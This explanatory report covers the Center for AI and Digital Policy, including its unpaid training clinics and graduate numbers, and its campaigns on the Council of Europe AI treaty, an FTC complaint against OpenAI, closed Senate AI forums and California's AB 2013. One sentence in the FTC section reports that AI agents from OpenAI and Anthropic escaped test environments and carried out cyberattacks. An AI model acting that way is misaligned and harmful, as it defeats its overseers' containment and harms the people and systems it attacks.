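The clinic is entirely online and takes about six hours a week for twelve weeks, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *AI Policy Clinics*. On Mondays an instructor introduces a topic, such as the history of AI or its regulation, and sets an assignment. Small groups discuss the work on Fridays. To earn the AI Policy Certificate, trainees must complete and present their research, pass a 50-question multiple-choice test and sign a statement of professional ethics.

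Graduates can go on to an advanced clinic, where they lead a team of newer trainees and coordinate the team's updates to the Index. For the advanced certificate, they take a 25-question test and write an essay. Trainees rate countries against the best-known frameworks taught in the course, including the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO recommendation.

Everyone in these courses belongs to the Research Group. Two smaller groups work on the Center's advocacy:

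- The Policy Group follows international organisations and governments and drafts the Center's statements to them. It has teams for the Council of Europe, the EU, the G7 and G20, the OECD, the UN and the "Global Majority".
- The Legal Group covers US law. CAIDP says that it handles open government requests and friend-of-the-court briefs.

Members of the Policy Group can earn a third certificate. The clinic page lists four certificates because the Legal Group's is counted separately. According to the page, the Legal Group is only for law students and recent law graduates who score at least 90 percent on both tests, but CAIDP's list of the summer 2026 group includes several undergraduates.

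Members of the Global Academic Network, the Center's academic advisers, can join the Policy Group without taking the courses. According to the Center, two of these advisers, Renee Cummings of the University of Virginia and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of the University of Pretoria, were on the panel for the Index published in 2023.

Participants pay no fees. Philanthropic funders and other sources cover the cost, according to UMass (2025), which advertised the course to its students. The Center's terms do not mention paying participants. Each trainee gives the Center about 70 hours, including class time, in exchange for the training and a certificate.

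Some trainees advance quickly. April Yoder, a historian at the University of New Haven, led a team in spring 2024, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Spring 2024 Research Group*. A year later she was editor-in-chief of the Index. Work on the next edition has already begun. In the Center's *CAIDP Community*, a spring 2026 graduate describes himself as a named researcher on the 2027 Index.

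### How large is the network?

The Center publishes its own half-yearly figures. The table adds the number of new graduates, calculated from the totals.

| Date | Graduates, total | New graduates | Acceptance rate | Research Group participants | Countries, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 5 | 5 | 100% | — | — |
| January 2022 | 33 | 28 | 100% | — | — |
| July 2022 | 83 | 50 | 93% | — | — |
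| January 2023 | 207 | 124 | 89% | 600 | 61 |
| July 2023 | 333 | 126 | 91% | 916 | 88 |
| January 2024 | 523 | 190 | 63% | 1,141 | 102 |
| July 2024 | 720 | 197 | 29% | 1,200 | 102 |
| January 2025 | 958 | 238 | 36% | 1,334 | 121 |
| July 2025 | 1,171 | 213 | 34% | 1,543 | 122 |
| January 2026 | 1,407 | 236 | — | 1,782 | 130 |

Far fewer people go beyond the first course. By January 2026 the advanced clinic had 232 graduates and the Policy Group 69.

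The Center does not give annual applicant numbers. It mentions "over 600" for one undated clinic. UMass reported more than 1,500 applications for 400 places in an earlier round, an acceptance rate of about 27 percent, which is close to the Center's figure for July 2024. Demand clearly rose after 2023, since the Center went from accepting nearly everyone to accepting about a third of applicants while its classes grew only modestly.

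The participant figures are less reliable. The Center calls them "active" participants, but 1,782 is far too many for classes that produce about 240 graduates. They can't be a running total either, because they rose by only 59 in the first half of 2024, when 197 people graduated. For autumn 2023, the Center reported "more than 162" participants from 61 countries, about 60 percent of them from Africa and Asia, while its own table implies 190 graduates in that half-year. The only outside figure fits the graduate count better. The NCCU School of Law put the spring 2023 class at over 100, and 126 people graduated.

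The graduate totals also help explain why recent editions of the Index have so many contributors. In April 2024 the Center credited over 500 people, and it had 523 graduates at the start of that year. In 2025 it credited over 1,000 and had 958 graduates, and in 2026 it credited 1,483 and had 1,407. The Center seems to count nearly everyone who has ever taken the course as a contributor, including many who worked only on earlier editions.

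## What has it campaigned for, and with what result?

The Center has pressed for binding AI rules in Strasbourg, Brussels and Washington since 2021 and has got part of what it asked for. The Council of Europe adopted an AI treaty, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated OpenAI. But many others wanted the same things, some of them before the Center existed, and there is little evidence that the Center caused either outcome. It also had some clear defeats: the treaty has a national security exemption that the Center opposed, the FTC never ordered the halt the Center wanted, and the Senate kept its AI forums closed.

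### Europe, 2021 to 2024

Politicians at the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, were considering a binding AI law before the Center became involved. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a page of documents on the treaty, records that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly called for "strong and swift action" in 2020 and warned that self-regulation had not been enough. That September, ministers from the member states asked an expert committee to study a possible legal instrument.

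The Center became an observer at that committee in February 2021 and answered its survey on what the law should contain. It supported the committee's draft recommendations, especially on transparency, accountability, fairness and redress, and asked for a legally binding instrument covering all sectors. It also warned that police use of facial recognition often requires mass surveillance, an issue Rotenberg had campaigned on at EPIC. More unusually, it suggested that institutions use AI to find their own gaps and inequalities before adopting it as a "solution".

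The committee unanimously recommended a legal framework at the end of 2021, and in June 2022 the member governments told its successor to draft one quickly. The Center had mostly endorsed what the committee was already proposing, so it probably added support for the plan without doing much to shape it.

During the same period the Center met members of the European Parliament, which was working on the EU AI Act. It lists a meeting in Washington on 4 November 2021 with members of the Parliament's special committee on AI, and another on 26 May 2022 with a delegation from its civil liberties committee. These meetings show that the Center had access to people working on the law, but not that it changed the text. The Act restricts social scoring, as the Universal Guidelines do, but the European Commission had included a ban in its first draft in April 2021, before either meeting. Negotiators agreed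 on the final Act in December 2023.

In January 2023 the Council's committee excluded civil society organisations from the group drafting the treaty. The Center, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and Global Partners Digital protested, and civil society groups asked to at least be allowed to observe the drafting sessions. Civil society groups continued to take part in the wider negotiations as observers.

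That September, civil society groups warned that a national security exemption could help authoritarian governments. They proposed to the negotiators that the treaty either leave national security out altogether or allow governments to restrict rights on that ground only where the law clearly provided for it and the restriction was necessary and proportionate. In January 2024, the Center sought support for a citizens' declaration on the negotiations and pointed readers to a report about a proposed exemption for the private sector.

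Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 with exemptions for both national security and the private sector. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other measures". *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concluded that the private sector and national security exemptions would probably limit the treaty's effectiveness.

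The Center got some of what it had asked for in its survey reply. Governments that join must provide legal remedies for victims of human rights violations, set up independent oversight, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But these were also the committee's own aims, and other observers supported them.

### The complaint about OpenAI

The Center's best-known campaign in Washington began on 8 March 2023, when Hickok testified at a House Oversight Committee hearing. The committee had asked whether the country was ready for a "tech revolution" in AI. She said it was not, because it lacked the guardrails, laws, public education and government expertise to manage the changes. She also warned that the United States was losing its international leadership on AI policy.

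OpenAI released GPT-4 the following week. On 20 March, Hickok and Rotenberg announced in an open letter, reproduced by CAIDP (2023), that they would ask the FTC to "hit the pause button". They also called for a national commission on AI's effects on American society. They invited the public to send evidence for the complaint but ruled out general policy arguments and "rhetorical statements".

Rotenberg had already filed FTC complaints while leading EPIC, against the tennis rating company Universal Tennis in 2017 and the hiring software company HireVue in 2019. He and Hickok signed the new complaint on 30 March, together with two research fellows and two research assistants, one of them Christabel Randolph.

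CAIDP's *In the matter of OpenAI, Inc* (2023) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, for example through a claim the company cannot support. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

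Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's own reports on GPT-4. The company had acknowledged that the model could reinforce demeaning stereotypes. It had listed disinformation, weapons proliferation and cybersecurity among the risks, and had called its safety measures "limited" and "brittle". The Center added that ChatGPT had shown some users' chat histories to other people, and that OpenAI would not disclose how it had built or trained GPT-4. In the Center's view, OpenAI had knowingly released a dangerous product without an independent assessment.

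This evidence fits a charge of unfairness better than one of deception, since it is hard to show that a company misled people about risks it had published. The Center argued that OpenAI could not escape responsibility with a disclaimer, and quoted the FTC's own advice from ten days earlier that merely warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient". But an unfairness case also requires weighing the harm against the benefits, and the complaint's legal analysis states that test without applying it to GPT-4.

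The Center also argued that GPT-4 met none of the standards in the FTC's 2020 guidance, which said that AI tools should be transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound, and should foster accountability. It presented the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines as "established public policies", which the FTC may consider when deciding whether a practice is unfair. That was reasonable for the OECD principles, which the US government had endorsed, but less so for the Universal Guidelines, which came from civil society. The Center acknowledged in a footnote that the law does not allow the FTC to use public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair.

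The Center asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, find that the release of GPT-4 broke the law, and then:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT;
- require independent assessments before any future deployment and throughout the product's life;
- make OpenAI comply with the agency's AI guidance before deploying GPT further;
- create a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4;
- begin making rules for the whole generative AI market.

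In settlements in 2021 and 2022, the FTC had required two companies to delete algorithms as well as the personal data they had obtained improperly. Halting the commercial release of a general-purpose model would have gone much further than these precedents. It would also have stopped only OpenAI, while the market-wide rules the Center requested could have reached its competitors.

In their open letter, Hickok and Rotenberg anticipated the objection that a halt would keep a useful technology from the public. "We favor growth and innovation," they wrote, but they argued that institutions and laws needed time to catch up, and that people could not manage the risks without control of these systems. They wanted the pause to continue until safeguards were in place and gave no fixed length for it.

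The complaint was part of a wider push. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Rotenberg signed it. The Center told the FTC that its complaint had "precisely" the same focus, but the letter was about training future models, and the complaint was about selling an existing one. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, described a coordinated effort with groups in Europe, where the consumer federation BEUC asked authorities to investigate ChatGPT. Ursula Pachl, who was BEUC's spokesperson on the matter, is now on the Center's board.

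### What the FTC did

At first the FTC did not respond. A speaker for the Center told the agency that the Center had "not even received an acknowledgement" and asked whether the FTC would investigate. The Center filed new evidence on 10 July. Three days later, the press reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena.

The demand concerned possible unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices, and possible harm to consumers, including to their reputations. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the agency also asked how the company trained its models, assessed their risks and described them to the public. The Center said the demand "closely traces" its complaint, and later described the inquiry as the one it had requested.

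The Center can plausibly claim to have helped bring about the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, because it publicly asked for one and an investigation followed within four months on many of the same subjects. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI facing FTC investigation over potentially deceptive business practices* (2023) also noted the sequence. But the FTC had been warning companies about AI well before the complaint, including twice in February and March 2023, and regulators elsewhere were already paying attention to ChatGPT. The evidence filed on 10 July probably made no difference, because three days is very little time to prepare a detailed subpoena. The timing and overlap do not show whether the agency would have acted without the Center.

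The FTC did not order a halt. On 14 November the Center filed a second, 37-page supplement urging the agency's chair, Lina Khan, to advance the investigation. It cited enforcement actions abroad, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments that it said OpenAI had broken. In October 2024 Rotenberg's former organisation, EPIC, filed its own complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024). The 2023 investigation does not seem to have produced any public finding or order.

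The FTC is now investigating OpenAI again, along with Anthropic and other AI companies. It opened the new inquiry in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. The agency subpoenaed both companies in October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

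The new investigation overlaps with the Center's earlier concern that companies were releasing systems they could not fully control. But the recent incidents explain it much more directly than a complaint about GPT-4 from three years earlier. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) describes those incidents and does not mention the Center.

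### The Senate and Zoom

While the OpenAI complaint was pending, the Center objected to the off-the-record AI briefings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had arranged for senators. In a letter to Schumer on 15 June 2023, the Center and Revanur's group, Encode Justice, supported his aim of bipartisan legislation but asked him to publish the briefing materials, open future meetings to the public, and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems.

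Schumer then held nine "AI Insight Forums" behind closed doors, so the letter failed in its main request. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, did later compile a partial account of who attended and what they discussed.

On 31 August the Center filed another FTC complaint, about Zoom's use of machine learning and AI. The Center still lists the complaint among its campaigns but reports no FTC action on it. The Zoom complaint has received far less attention than the OpenAI complaint.

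### Signatures for the treaty

The Council of Europe opened its AI treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and nine states and the EU signed that day. CAIDP then campaigned for more signatures by publishing a call to nations and collecting endorsements from supporters such as Pascal Pichonnaz, president of the European Law Institute. Its Index also gives countries an incentive, since they can now earn points for supporting the treaty.

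Eleven more states have signed since the opening day, including Canada and Japan in February 2025, Switzerland that March, Ukraine in May and Uruguay in September. The most recent was Albania, in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in October 2026.

These numbers offer little evidence of the Center's influence. Most of the later signatories already had a stake in the treaty, since Canada, Japan, Uruguay and all the Council's member states had helped negotiate it. The endorsements show that respected lawyers and scholars support the treaty, but not that the campaign persuaded any government to sign.

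A country is bound by the treaty's terms only once it ratifies. Only the EU has done so, on 15 May 2026. The treaty takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified.

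Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) wrote in a November article, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, that the treaty had the support of "almost 50 nations" and should enter into force in 2027. The number of nations probably counts the EU's 27 members individually, which would give 47. Entry into force in 2027 is possible, but four more governments would have to ratify the treaty by about September that year.

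Even then, the effect on companies will vary. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles directly to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will meet its obligations for companies through its AI Act, so the treaty may change little for businesses there.

### Defending state laws

Congress has not passed a general AI law, which has made state laws more important to the Center. On 13 May 2025, it urged the National Association of Attorneys General, whose members enforce state law, to oppose federal legislation that would override state AI rules. House Republicans had just proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those rules.

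Three days later, 40 attorneys general asked Congress to reject the ban, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Center wanted this result, but the attorneys general had strong reasons of their own to defend their powers, and such a lopsided vote reflects a much broader coalition. The dispute resumed that December, when President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

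The Center's next defence of a state law was in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data. The Center had endorsed the bill in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, arguing that it exposed trade secrets, compelled speech and was unconstitutionally vague.

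In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) explained the case to potential supporters and invited other groups to file briefs. On 21 July CAIDP filed a friend-of-the-court brief jointly with the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and several AI researchers.

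The researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they said that undisclosed data can contain personal information, illegal material, bias and test questions that inflate a model's scores. Outputs alone do not reliably reveal these problems.

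While planning the brief, the Center also argued that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency, outsiders cannot check whether the data has been removed. But a high-level summary may be too general to show this. The Center stressed that the law does not require companies to publish source code or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This limit makes the law easier to defend in court but less useful for checking safety.

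The Center was one of several groups on California's side. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University also filed a brief, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) describes another, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups. The judge had refused to suspend the law months before any of these briefs were filed, so the Center's brief could not have influenced that decision. In July, the Center expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

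### Open hearings again

After the Democrats won the Senate in November 2026, Hickok and Rotenberg returned to their complaint about Schumer. They urged the next Senate leader, in their article of 30 November, to hold AI hearings in public. They cited exit polls in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. They also cited Pew surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026.

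They partly blamed the closed forums for the failure of bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data. Without public hearings, they argued, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Public hearings may not have been enough, since Hickok testified at one in 2023 and Congress did not pass the laws she asked for either. The new Senate will not meet until January 2027, so its leaders have not yet had a chance to act on the request.
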